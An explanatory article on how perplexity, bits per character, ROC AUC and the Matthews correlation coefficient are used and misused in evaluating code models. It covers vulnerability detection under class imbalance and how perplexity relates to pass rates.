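# Perplexity, ROC AUC and the Matthews Correlation Coefficient in Evaluating Code Models

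## Which questions about a code model do the three measures answer?

Code models are machine-learning models that work on source code. Some write code or predict how a file continues, and others classify existing code, for example as vulnerable or safe. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts code. The other two measures apply to classification. The area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC, where ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic") measures how well a model's scores rank pieces of code, for example with vulnerable functions above safe ones. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures the quality of one fixed set of yes/no decisions. A model may predict code very well but classify it badly, and a detector that ranks code usefully may still make poor yes/no decisions.

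### Predicting and writing code

A code language model reads a program as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a variable name. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After `for i in`, a model might give 0.6 to `range`, 0.1 to `enumerate` and tiny amounts to thousands of other tokens. To generate code, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To measure prediction, a researcher runs the model on existing code and records the probability it gave to each actual next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of these tokens, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

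Two common tasks use the model in this way. *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a collection of benchmarks for code models, defines code completion as predicting the next token or a whole line after a given piece of code. In its text-to-code generation task, the model writes code from a description in ordinary language. People who use generated code mostly care whether it works, so researchers often run the programs against tests and report the share that pass, called the pass rate.

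*The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues, 2025) calls perplexity an "intrinsic" metric, because it measures the model's confidence in its own predictions, and contrasts it with "downstream" metrics such as the pass rate, which measure practical usefulness. The paper cites a review that found more than 300 papers using 18 different downstream metrics for code generation, and only one study that relied on perplexity as a main metric.

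### Sorting code

The other tasks are classification tasks. In vulnerability detection, the model judges whether code contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Defect prediction is broader and identifies components likely to contain bugs of any kind. In clone detection, the model judges whether two code fragments do the same thing. Researchers usually pose vulnerability detection as a yes/no question. Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, found that 156 of 227 studies did so. The item judged is most often a single function, though some data sets label whole files, individual changes or single lines.

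A classifier's raw output is a score for each item, and there are two main ways to get one from a language model. One is to replace the layer that predicts tokens with a small layer that outputs a class, and then fine-tune the model on labelled examples. The other is to keep the original layer and read its token probabilities. De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, used the second method in a search for memory-safety flaws across more than 4,000 open-source C and C++ projects. They asked the model a fixed question about a function, read the probabilities of the permitted answers, and rescaled those probabilities to add up to one. If the model gives 0.30 to "Yes", 0.10 to "No", and the other 0.60 to tokens that are not answers, the function's score is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75.

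A detector turns a score into a decision by using a threshold, the cut-off above which it flags an item. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes 0.5 as the usual choice and also tests thresholds tuned on a separate validation set. The results for CodeBERT, a Microsoft model pre-trained on code and text, were mixed. On functions from the image library LibTIFF, the tuned threshold cut false alarms from seven to three, and the detector still found 8 of the 15 vulnerable functions. On another image library, LibPNG, the detector found half of the vulnerable functions at the default threshold and none at the tuned one. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the validation data and the test data.

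Scores can also be used largely without a threshold. De Wachter and colleagues sort candidate functions by score and pass them, highest first, to stronger AI agents and human reviewers, because a score can be useful for ordering even when it is very inaccurate as a probability. In one of their evaluations, a model's average predicted probability of a flaw was 0.35, while the true rate was 0.005. The model therefore had very poor calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

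ROC AUC fits the ranking use. It is the probability that a random positive item gets a higher score than a random negative one, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. MCC is the correlation between the detector's decisions and the true labels, so it requires a threshold. It ranges from -1 to +1, with 0 for random guessing.

### The confusion matrix

In a hypothetical example, a vulnerability detector scans 10,000 functions, 100 of which are vulnerable, and flags 575 at its chosen threshold.

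| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
| Safe | 495 false positives | 9,405 true negatives | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Such a table is a confusion matrix. "Positive" refers to the class the detector looks for, here vulnerable code, and "true" or "false" to whether the decision was right. Most classifier measures, including MCC, are calculated from these four counts. ROC AUC needs the scores themselves, because many different rankings of the 10,000 functions would produce this same table at one threshold.

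| Rate | Meaning | Example detector |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all items that are positive | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |
| Recall (true positive rate) | Share of positive items that the detector flags | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of negative items that the detector flags | 495 / 9,900 = 5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are positive | 80 / 575 = 13.9% |
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | 9,485 / 10,000 = 94.9% |

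Even with a detector that has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, a reviewer reads about seven flagged functions for every real vulnerability if about 1% of functions are vulnerable. Safe functions are so common that 5% of them far outnumber 80% of the vulnerable ones.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports the same problem in traditional analysis tools and language-model detectors run on large, current software projects. Most of the traditional tools' warnings were false positives, and the language-model detectors also had high false discovery rates (the share of warnings that are wrong, or one minus precision). An AI coding agent checked most of the warnings, with 94% accuracy on the 621 cases that people checked by hand.

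The labels that define the rows of a confusion matrix can also be wrong. Many data sets label a function vulnerable simply because a security patch changed it. In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used AI agents to build and run attacks on all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three widely used data sets. The agents confirmed 57% of the labels, overturned 19% and left most of the rest undecided. When a detector correctly leaves a harmless function unflagged but the data set labels it vulnerable, the matrix counts a false negative.

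### Why accuracy fails

The example detector's accuracy is 94.9%. A detector that flags nothing gets 9,900 of the 10,000 functions right, for an accuracy of 99%, but finds no vulnerabilities.

The silent detector misses every positive, so its errors equal the working detector's true positives plus its false negatives. The working detector's errors are its false negatives plus its false positives. Both totals include the same false negatives, so the working detector is more accurate only if it has more true positives than false positives, which means a precision above 50%. The example detector has 415 more false positives than true positives, so its accuracy is 4.15 points lower (415 out of 10,000). Accuracy counts a wasted review and a missed vulnerability as equally bad, which few security teams would accept.

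Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) built a data set called PrimeVul for *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. Its test portion has 695 vulnerable and 25,216 benign functions, so answering "benign" every time is 97.3% accurate. The five models they fine-tuned on PrimeVul were all less accurate than that, scoring between 96.65% and 97.02%.

In the same experiments, ranking two detectors by accuracy puts them in the wrong order. The model UniXcoder reached 97.27% accuracy on the PrimeVul test after training on an older data set, BigVul, and 96.86% after training on PrimeVul itself. The published accuracy and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) imply that the first version found about 7 of the 695 vulnerable functions, while the second found about 111 despite its lower accuracy.

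Even when a detector beats always answering "not vulnerable", the margin can be too small to notice. In the study by Guo and colleagues, CodeBERT reached 99.77% accuracy on functions from Asterisk, a framework for communications software. It found four of the nine vulnerable functions in the test set and raised one false alarm, making six errors in total. A detector that flagged nothing would have made nine errors, but its accuracy would have been only about 0.1 percentage points lower because the test set had well over two thousand functions.

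Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, examined a random sample of papers from 2019 to 2023. Of 97 classifier experiments, 38 reported accuracy, although defective components are almost always the minority in defect prediction. AUC appeared in 53 and MCC in only 17. Destefanis and colleagues point out that, of the common measures, only these two have a fixed value for guessing, 0.5 for AUC and 0 for MCC, however common defects are.

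### Why the positive class is rare

Few functions in a maintained program are vulnerable, partly because developers fix the flaws they find. Guo and colleagues give one vulnerability in every 500 functions as an example for C code by experienced developers. The rate depends on whether functions or files are counted. If each file held twenty functions and flaws occurred independently, one flawed function in 500 would mean that about 4% of files contained a flaw.

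Clones are rare because even a small project has many possible pairs of functions. A project with 1,000 functions has 499,500 pairs, and if every function had exactly one duplicate, 500 of those pairs, or 0.1%, would be clones.

Test data often have a very different balance because of how people collected them. BigCloneBench, one of the CodeXGLUE data sets, has more than 6 million true clone pairs and 260,000 false ones, so about 96% of its pairs are positive. Among the vulnerability data sets that Kaniewski and colleagues tabulate, the vulnerable share is 0.7% in ReposVul, 2.9% in PrimeVul, 48% in Devign and 50% or more in six others. Devign's builders drew its functions from security-related changes to two C projects. Kaniewski and colleagues regard the sets with a small vulnerable share as the realistic ones.

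Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from a single row of the confusion matrix, so a change in prevalence alone doesn't affect them. Precision and accuracy use both rows, so they change with prevalence. The next table keeps the example detector's recall at 80% and its false positive rate at 5%, and changes only the share of vulnerable functions.

| Prevalence | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
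|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.1% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 16.8% | 76.4% | 92.5% | 83.2% |
| 1% | 13.9% | 94.9% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 3.1% | 95.0% | 99.8% |

As precision collapses from 94% to 3%, accuracy goes up.

Accuracy is a reasonable measure in the case shown in the top row. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) uses accuracy as its main measure because all of its test sets pair each vulnerable function with a benign one. F1 can be misleading on such test sets, because a model that calls every function vulnerable gets an F1 of 0.67 and an accuracy of only 50%.

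A balanced test is useful for comparing how well models tell the two classes apart without mixing in the effect of prevalence, as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) argues. The paper also adds a skewed test to show how the models would behave in deployment. That test has 1,019 vulnerable and 5,032 benign functions, a prevalence of 16.8%. This corresponds to the second row of the table, where three in four flags are correct, but it is still more than eighty times the one in 500 that Guo and colleagues give for real C code.

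## What does perplexity measure in source code, and what distorts it?

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts source code, but its value depends partly on the token count, which varies by model. The average also gives a semicolon and a function name equal weight, and the choice of test files can shift the result.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

Suppose a file has N tokens and a model assigns them the probabilities p1, p2, …, pN, each calculated from the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole file, which is tiny even when the model predicts well. Software therefore averages the logarithms instead. With the sign reversed, this average is the cross-entropy:

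cross-entropy = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N

perplexity = exp(cross-entropy)

In the earlier example, where the model gave `range` a probability of 0.6, that token adds 0.51 to the sum if it is the actual next token. Many papers use base-2 logarithms, which express cross-entropy in bits. The token then adds 0.74 bits, and raising 2 to the power of the average gives the same perplexity.

Perplexity also equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. A perplexity of 4 therefore means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1. As Kotti and colleagues note, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size. A model can do worse, because a confident wrong guess leaves almost no probability for the right token.

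Developers train language models by minimising cross-entropy, so a reported loss converts directly into perplexity. A loss of 0.47 in natural logarithms is a perplexity of 1.60. However, training loss is measured on the text the model is learning from, and a fair evaluation needs files from outside the training data.

### Tokenizers and bits per character

Each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If two models assign the same total probability to a 40-character line, equivalent to 8 bits, but their tokenizers cut it into different numbers of tokens, their per-token perplexities will differ.

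| | Tokenizer 1 | Tokenizer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| Tokens | 10 | 16 |
| Bits per token | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity | 1.74 | 1.41 |
| Bits per character | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The model with 16 tokens has a much lower perplexity, although it predicted the line no better. Bits per character (BPC) removes the difference by dividing the total cost by the number of characters, which is the same for every model:

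BPC = total bits / characters = (bits per token) × (tokens / characters)

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses the product form to study how BPC relates to benchmark scores. The first factor is the loss, and the second depends on the tokenizer, so models that share a tokenizer can be compared on loss alone. Comparing models from different families requires the full product. Dividing a loss in natural logarithms by 0.693 (ln 2) converts it to bits.

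Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022) solved the same problem differently in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*. Each model predicted the code with its own tokenizer, but they divided its total log-probability by a token count from Pygments, a tool that splits source code by the rules of each programming language. This keeps the familiar scale of perplexity but requires splitting rules for every language in the test.

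BPC depends on how programmers lay out their code. If a formatter adds 12 spaces of indentation to the 40-character line, and those spaces add 0.4 bits to the line's total, BPC falls from 0.20 to 0.16 even though the model predicts the code itself no better. Comparing models on identical files avoids this problem, but it remains when comparing the BPC of two programming languages.

### What the average hides

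Suppose a line has ten tokens and the last one, perhaps a variable name, determines whether the code is correct. Model A is nearly certain about the nine routine tokens but gives the last one a probability of 0.01 and gives most of the remaining probability to a wrong name. Model B is less sure of the routine tokens but gives the last one a probability of 0.90.

| | Nine routine tokens | Decisive token | Cross-entropy | Perplexity | Greedy decoding |
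|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.99 each | 0.01 | 0.470 | 1.60 | Wrong |
| Model B | 0.60 each | 0.90 | 0.470 | 1.60 | Right |

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Model B gets the whole line right, because any token with a probability above 0.5 must be the most probable one. Model A writes nine correct tokens and then the wrong name.

Perplexity depends only on the product of the token probabilities, which is about 0.009 for both models. If software sampled each token from the model's probabilities, either model would produce the exact line about once in 110 attempts. Perplexity therefore reflects how likely random sampling is to produce one exact text, but coding tools often favour the most probable tokens, and many different programs can be correct.

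*The Perplexity Paradox* (Johnson, 2026) gives some experimental evidence that a few tokens can matter far more than the rest, though it concerns tokens in the model's input. Johnson deleted tokens from programming prompts until 30% to 50% remained, then tested the programs the models wrote. Only 13 of 244 passed. When Johnson restored the function's signature (the line that gives its name and parameters) to the shortened prompts, 96 of 244 passed. Without the signature, 86% of failures were undefined-name errors, probably because the tests called a function whose name the model could no longer see. The experiment didn't vary perplexity itself, so it supports only the point that some tokens matter more than others.

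Johnson also averaged perplexity token by token, which makes the mean sensitive to outliers. Python keywords in the prompts had a mean perplexity of 928,636, against 11,697 for ordinary content words, and Johnson concluded that code syntax is hard for language models to predict. But there were only 46 keywords, and their standard deviation was about 6.1 million, which is possible only if a single token accounts for more than 90% of the average. The standard formula averages logarithms before taking the exponential, which greatly reduces the influence of such outliers.

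### How predictable is code?

Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, measured the predictability of code with n-gram models, which estimate the next token by counting what followed the same few tokens in a training text. They removed the comments from ten Java projects, trained a model on nine tenths of each project and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times. They did the same with two collections of English texts. English averaged about 10 bits per word without context and a little under 8 bits when the model used the preceding words. Java fell below 2 bits per token in some cases. These figures correspond to perplexities of a little under 256 for English with context and less than 4 for the most predictable Java.

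Java has a much simpler grammar than English, so Hindle and colleagues checked whether grammar alone explained Java's lower cross-entropy. They trained a model on one project and tested it on the other nine. Cross-entropy was always lower within a project than between projects, and they concluded that the regularity came from each project's own habits rather than from Java's syntax. The test shows that projects have such habits, but it doesn't show how much of the low cross-entropy comes from syntax, because a model trained on any Java project predicts Java's punctuation well in all of them.

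Rahman (2018), in *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code*, found that tokens belonging to the language itself, especially separators such as semicolons and brackets, made up 59% of the Java tokens, and that 40% of all two-token sequences ended in a separator. These tokens can greatly lower overall perplexity. If a model's loss were 0.5 bits on each of them and 5 bits on every other token, its overall perplexity would be about 5, but its perplexity on the other tokens alone would be 32.

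*Natural Software Revisited* (Rahman, Palani and Rigby, 2019), a study of 134 projects in seven languages, found that code without its syntax tokens was only slightly more predictable than English. The study also compared code with technical discussions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, because the general English collections covered centuries of different styles and subjects. According to *Is Code Really More 'Natural' Than English?*, a short summary of the study, Java without syntax was about 10% to 20% more repetitive than this technical English.

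*Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) reports a different result from a similar experiment. The researchers removed keywords, operators and punctuation from code, and punctuation and grammatical words such as "the" from English. The remaining code vocabulary was more repetitive than the complete code. Both teams still found code more predictable than English after removing syntax, but they disagree about how much more. The size of the gap seems to depend on which words the researchers removed and which English texts they used.

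Some of the remaining predictability comes from shared libraries. Rahman and colleagues found that calls to Java's standard library were much more predictable than English, since programmers open and close files in much the same way across projects. *Perplexed* (Cooper and Scholak, 2024) found a similar pattern in neural code models, which were generally worse at predicting calls to a project's own methods than calls to external ones. A model can therefore have low perplexity on a file and still predict the project's own names badly. Reporting perplexity separately for syntax, library calls and project-specific names would show this difference.

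### Language mix, comments and copied files

Perplexity averaged over several programming languages depends on how much of the test is in each language. Suppose one model averages 0.8 bits per token on C and 1.4 on Python, while another averages 1.1 on both. They tie on an equal mix. If C makes up 70% of the test, the first model has the lower perplexity, 1.97 against 2.14. If Python makes up 70%, it has the higher one, 2.33 against 2.14. The ranking of PolyCoder, which Xu and colleagues trained on 12 languages, also depended on the language. About 22% of its training data was C and 6% was Python. PolyCoder had a lower perplexity on C than every other model in the comparison, including OpenAI's Codex, but it came fourth overall.

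Comments mix human language into the code. Hindle and colleagues removed them all, while Kotti and colleagues removed only standard headers such as licence notices and then measured the remaining files with and without comments. Comments raised perplexity by less than 1% and barely changed how the programming languages ranked by perplexity. Licence notices are a bigger concern, because thousands of projects carry the same text, and a model that has memorised it can predict those tokens at the top of each file almost perfectly, which lowers the file's perplexity.

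Copied files have a similar effect on a larger scale. Xu and colleagues removed nearly 30% of the files in their training collection because they were exact copies, and Kotti and colleagues removed 31% of their candidate test files. If 30% of the tokens in a test come from copies of training files and have an average loss of 0.1 bits, while the rest average 1 bit, the perplexity is 1.66 instead of 2.00. But the share of copied files can exaggerate the problem, because most of the copies that Kotti and colleagues found were empty or nearly empty and contribute few tokens.

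Removing copies within the test set doesn't guarantee that the test files are new to the model. Xu and colleagues removed test repositories that also appeared in the Pile, the public data set used to train several of the models they compared. They couldn't do this for Codex because OpenAI hadn't published its training data. Any overlap would have made Codex's perplexity too low, so PolyCoder's lead over Codex on C is fairly reliable, while Codex's leads in other languages are less certain.

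For their public test set, Xuyang and colleagues collected GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024, after the training cut-offs of the models they studied. New repositories often contain old code, so they removed near-duplicates. They also excluded code written by language models, because it could favour the models that produced it or related models. Such a test set becomes less reliable over time, since the training data of later models may include the same repositories.

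### Context windows

A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. If a researcher splits a long file into separate blocks, the model predicts the first tokens of each block with almost no context, which raises the perplexity. Cutting the file off at the end of the window is no better, because it leaves the rest of the file out of the test, and models with different windows are then tested on different text.

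*One Size Does Not Fit All* (2024), a study of how well perplexity identifies machine-written code, reports that the first few tokens strongly affect the perplexity of short snippets. For example, an opening token with a surprisal of 10 bits adds 0.5 bits to the per-token average of a 20-token snippet, which multiplies its perplexity by 1.41. In a 2,000-token file, the same token adds 0.005 bits to the average, which raises perplexity by about 0.3%.

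The usual remedy is a sliding window. Xuyang and colleagues move the window forward by a quarter of its length at a time. They keep all the probabilities from the first window, but only those for the new tokens from each later one. These new tokens have at least three quarters of a window of context, and seven eighths on average, but the model has to process most tokens four times.

Window size can greatly affect perplexity for code. In a trial on 15 files, Kotti and colleagues found that perplexity fell as they enlarged the window from 8 to 512 tokens. An early version of their study then used a 64-token window and ranked Ruby among the five most predictable languages for LLaMA 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. The latest version uses a 2,048-token window that moves 512 tokens at a time, and it places Ruby among the less predictable languages for every model, including LLaMA 3.2 1B. The choice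 of model therefore can't explain the difference, but the window may not be the only cause because the team also changed the sample of files.

### Differences between languages, models and data sets

The latest version of the study by Kotti and colleagues covers 2,254 files from 881 GitHub projects, 161 for each of 14 languages. The researchers measured the perplexity of every file under 18 open models, including members of the LLaMA, Mistral, StarCoder, Qwen and Gemma families. To avoid files that the models had seen in training, they chose projects with GPL licences, because Meta had used only permissively licensed GitHub code for the first LLaMA model. This protection is weak for the other 17 models, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't confirm those models hadn't seen the files.

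The languages ranked in a similar order by perplexity across models. Shell scripts had the highest perplexity under all 18 models, and Java was always among the three lowest. Go and C# also ranked low, while Perl, R, Ruby, C and Python were in the higher half. Kotti and colleagues compared every pair of models by their median perplexity on each language, and the typical correlation was 0.95, but the absolute values differed between models.

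The ranking of languages partly carried over to other files. Kotti and colleagues repeated the measurement on the PolyCoder test files, which share nine languages with their own sample. For each model they compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was positive for all 18 models, ranging from 0.30 to 0.85 with a median of 0.73. PHP moved from fourth place to first, and with only nine languages, one such move changes the correlation considerably.

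Kotti and colleagues suggest that strongly typed languages are easier to predict because declared types limit what can come next. The evidence is thin. The comparison covers only 14 languages, C ranked worse than several scripting languages, and the grouping counts CSS, a language for styling web pages, as strongly typed. Newer languages also had lower perplexity, and several of the strongly typed languages are fairly new, so the data can't separate the effect of typing from that of age.

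Tokenizers could also account for part of the ranking. Kotti and colleagues calculated perplexity per token, using each model's own tokenizer. If a tokenizer splits one language into smaller pieces than another, the first language gets a lower perplexity for the same number of bits per character, as in the 40-character line example. The 18 models would still agree if their tokenizers split the languages in similar ways. Calculating BPC for the same files would show how much of the ranking remains, although layout differences between languages would then affect the comparison.

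Kotti and colleagues propose that teams could review high-perplexity code more closely. But people wrote the test files, and the study didn't compare perplexity with test failures or defects, so the ranking doesn't show in which languages a model writes the most reliable code.

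## Does lower perplexity mean that a model writes more correct code?

Among base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text, lower perplexity on unseen code usually goes with a higher pass rate. This link is strong when the models differ greatly in quality, but much weaker when they are similar. It can fail once developers train a model to follow instructions or compress it to run on cheaper hardware.

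### PolyCoder and Codex

Xu and colleagues found that their model, PolyCoder, had lower perplexity on C than Codex did. They also compared the models on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, each with a description and tests. PolyCoder's programs passed 5.6% of the time, and those of the largest Codex model passed 28.8% of the time. Even the smallest Codex model, which has 300 million parameters to PolyCoder's 2.7 billion, reached 13.2%.

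| Model | Perplexity on C | Perplexity on Python | HumanEval pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2.55 | 1.47 | 28.8% |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 2.82 | 2.68 | 11.6% |
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | 3.69 | 3.00 | 6.4% |
| PolyCoder (2.7 billion) | 2.33 | 3.18 | 5.6% |
| CodeParrot (1.5 billion) | 19.23 | 2.95 | 3.6% |

HumanEval contains no C and the study ran no other tests in C, so the results don't show which model wrote better C or whether PolyCoder's low perplexity on C was misleading. PolyCoder was trained on about 2.5 billion Python tokens and Codex on roughly 100 billion, which explains much of the difference between the two languages.

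The Python column allows a fairer comparison. In eight of the ten pairs of models, the model with lower Python perplexity also had the higher pass rate. Both exceptions involve CodeParrot, which was trained only on Python code. It predicted Python better than GPT-Neo and PolyCoder but passed fewer tests than either. Xu and colleagues concluded that perplexity is a useful guide to other measures and takes little compute. Five models are a small sample, though, and Codex's training data may have included the test files.

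### A straight line through 28 models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested the link on a much larger set of 28 base models, which had between 1.3 and 72 billion parameters. They measured each model's bits per character (BPC), with the same 1,900-token window, on 98 million characters of mostly Python code that had appeared on GitHub between June and September 2023. They then averaged each model's pass rates on HumanEval, MBPP (a set of basic Python problems) and DS-1000 (a set of data-science tasks).

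The average pass rate rose almost in a straight line as BPC fell. The Pearson correlation, which is -1 when all points lie exactly on a falling line, was -0.937. A model's average typically differed from the line by four percentage points. On individual benchmarks, the correlation ranged from -0.903 on HumanEval to -0.946 on DS-1000. Huang and colleagues think DS-1000 correlated most strongly because much of the GitHub code came from data science and machine learning.

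In the published figures, the fitted line rises by about 2.4 points for every 0.01 that BPC falls. An error of four points therefore corresponds to about 0.017 BPC, which is more than the difference between many neighbouring models. StarCoderBase passed 33.5% of HumanEval and Qwen-72B passed 49.4%, although their BPCs were almost the same, at 0.255 and 0.256. The DeepSeek-Coder models were consistently above the line. Huang and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on private data resembling the benchmark tasks, but they couldn't check this.

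The wide range of models also makes the correlation look stronger than it would in many practical comparisons. BPC ranged from 0.225 to 0.393, and average pass rates from 52% down to 8.5%. Among the ten models with the lowest BPC, the correlation in the same figures weakens to about -0.62. BPC easily separates a weak model from a strong one, but a developer choosing between several good models needs to run tests.

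The text used to measure bits per character (BPC) has to match the task. Huang and colleagues found that scores on knowledge and common-sense questions correlated much more weakly with BPC on GitHub code than with BPC on web pages.

### A curve instead of a line

Xuyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer code models and found no clear correlation between BPC and average scores on the three Python benchmarks. They suspected that the benchmark scores didn't accurately reflect the models' abilities. Base models often leave a placeholder where the code should be, or format an answer in a way that prevents the scoring software from finding the program. Some developers also include instruction data in pretraining, which raises scores on benchmarks with similar prompts.

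Xuyang and colleagues therefore changed both the text used to measure BPC and the benchmarks used to score the models. They measured BPC on 3,900 recent files from GitHub, with 17.2 million characters in nine languages. Python made up 41% of the characters, Java 12% and JavaScript 11%. For the scores, they combined existing benchmarks that cover writing, repairing and explaining code, and reasoning about what it does. These include HumanEval and MBPP, as well as McEval, which tests many programming languages, and two benchmarks for the database language SQL. They generated ten answers to each question and averaged the pass rates, giving the four kinds of task equal weight. The models ranged from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and came from families such as Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder, StarCoder and CodeLlama.

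Before testing, the researchers gave every model a short extra round of training, called format annealing. It used 4,995 questions and answers from public sources that they expected the models to have seen already, rewritten in the format of the benchmarks. Training stopped once the software could extract code from 99% of a model's answers on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, or after four passes through the data. StarCoder2-3B's empty answers fell from 136 to 1, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's from 13 to 4. The examples were solved programming problems, so the training may have taught some models more than the format.

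The logarithm of the combined score then fell in a straight line as BPC rose, with a Pearson correlation of -0.956. Each equal fall in BPC therefore multiplies the score by the same factor. If a fall of 0.05 multiplied the score by 1.3, successive falls of that size would take a model from 20% to 26%, 34% and 44%, with a larger gain each time. A short piece of such a curve looks almost straight, which is how Xuyang and colleagues explain the earlier result. The curve can't continue indefinitely, because no model can pass more than 100% of tests.

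Xuyang and colleagues report a typical error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for a straight line. These errors may not be in the same units, since the logarithmic fit predicts the logarithm of the score and the straight line presumably predicts the score itself. If they used natural logarithms, 0.057 is about 6% of the score, or a little over two points for a model that scores 40%. An error of 0.115 in the score itself would be 11.5 points. The logarithmic fit's advantage would then be larger than the reported errors indicate.

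The evidence for a logarithmic curve is weaker outside the data of Xuyang and colleagues. When a logarithmic curve and a straight line are each fitted to the 28 averages that Huang and colleagues published, the correlation is -0.94 either way, and the straight line has a slightly smaller error in points. Xuyang and colleagues also chose the logarithm only after comparing the two fits on their own models. They did find the same shape on a second, private set of code files, with the same correlation but a larger error of 0.09.

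The paper also reports several limits:

- The fits for single kinds of task were clearly worse than the combined fit. Repair varied most, because its benchmark has few test cases and they are difficult.
- Python fitted well but SQL fitted poorly. Xuyang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining data that consist mainly of Python.
- McEval showed no logarithmic relationship. Some models, especially from the Qwen family, followed their answers with long stretches of repeated or meaningless text, and their scores fell below 10%. OpenCoder-1.5B did much better than the larger OpenCoder-8B because of its results on C and C++.
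- The fit isn't accurate enough to calculate a benchmark score from BPC.

Newer models are also uneven across tasks. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on finite-element code, which engineers use to simulate physical structures. The models wrote each program in one attempt, without running it. Their pass rates ranged from 32.9% to 87.1%, with Claude Fable 5.1 the highest. GPT-5.6 Luna passed only 54.1% but came third at writing tests that distinguish correct code from faulty code. A single figure such as BPC can't predict both abilities when the models rank differently on them.

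### Why the link is only a correlation

Prediction and programming improve together across base models because larger models and better training data tend to improve both. But BPC gives no extra weight to the few tokens that determine whether a program works, so two models with the same BPC may write code of very different quality, as StarCoderBase and Qwen-72B did.

Models in one family usually share their design and training data and differ mainly in size. In the figures from Huang and colleagues, nine families include more than one size. In all nine, each larger model had both lower bits per character (BPC) and a higher average coding score. The pattern is less regular on single benchmarks. DeepSeek-Coder-33B had a lower BPC than the 6.7-billion-parameter version (0.225 against 0.262) but scored slightly lower on MBPP (60.4% against 60.6%).

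The family comparison is much less reliable when the models differ in what developers did to them after pretraining.

### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example requests and answers. Many then use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet a goal, such as programs that pass tests. These steps can raise both the pass rate and perplexity. For example, suppose programs X and Y are both correct, and human programmers write each equally often. A model that learns to write X almost every time still passes the tests, but it has higher perplexity on the human-written programs than a model that gives X and Y equal probability.

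| | Probability of X | Probability of Y | Probability of a wrong program | Pass rate | Average cost of X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 40% | 2.3 bits |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 92% | 2.9 bits |

The model now solves the task far more often, but it predicts the human-written programs less well because it has nearly stopped writing Y. A model can pass the tests by writing any one correct program, but its perplexity rises if it gives low probability to the other correct programs that people write.

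Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, measured this decline in prediction on a mixture of books, web pages, papers and code. Their measure divides the number of bits a model saves per token, after a fixed adjustment, by the logarithm of the computation it uses. Seed-OSS, an open model with 36 billion parameters, scored 0.1763 before instruction training and 0.1600 after. By their formula, its loss rose from about 2.61 to 3.20 bits per token, which raised its perplexity from about 6.1 to 9.2. Including instruction data in pretraining lowered the score only from 0.17633 to 0.17628.

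Yuan and colleagues attribute the larger falls in recent models to advanced reinforcement learning. The Seed-OSS comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of other training between the two versions. Only part of the text was code, and the experiment didn't compare the change in loss with a change in pass rate. It does show that comparing one developer's base model with another's finished model on loss would be unfair to the finished one. Huang and colleagues left out fine-tuned models because they learn to predict answers to requests instead of arbitrary text.

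The base model's loss can still be informative about the finished model. Yuan and colleagues compared their measure on code with developer-reported scores on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. The Gemma 3 family scored 0.039 on the measure, and Gemma-3-12B scored 25.7 on the benchmark. Three models from families that scored above 0.15 on the measure reached 57.0, 57.5 and 61.6 on the benchmark. This is weak evidence about perplexity itself, because the measure depends mostly on tokenizer efficiency and because GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 wrote the test code.

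Following instructions may also be a separate skill from prediction. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), a study of 47 models, found that how well a model compressed web text predicted its results in maths, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not in instruction following. Writing a program to a specification requires both knowing how to code and following instructions.

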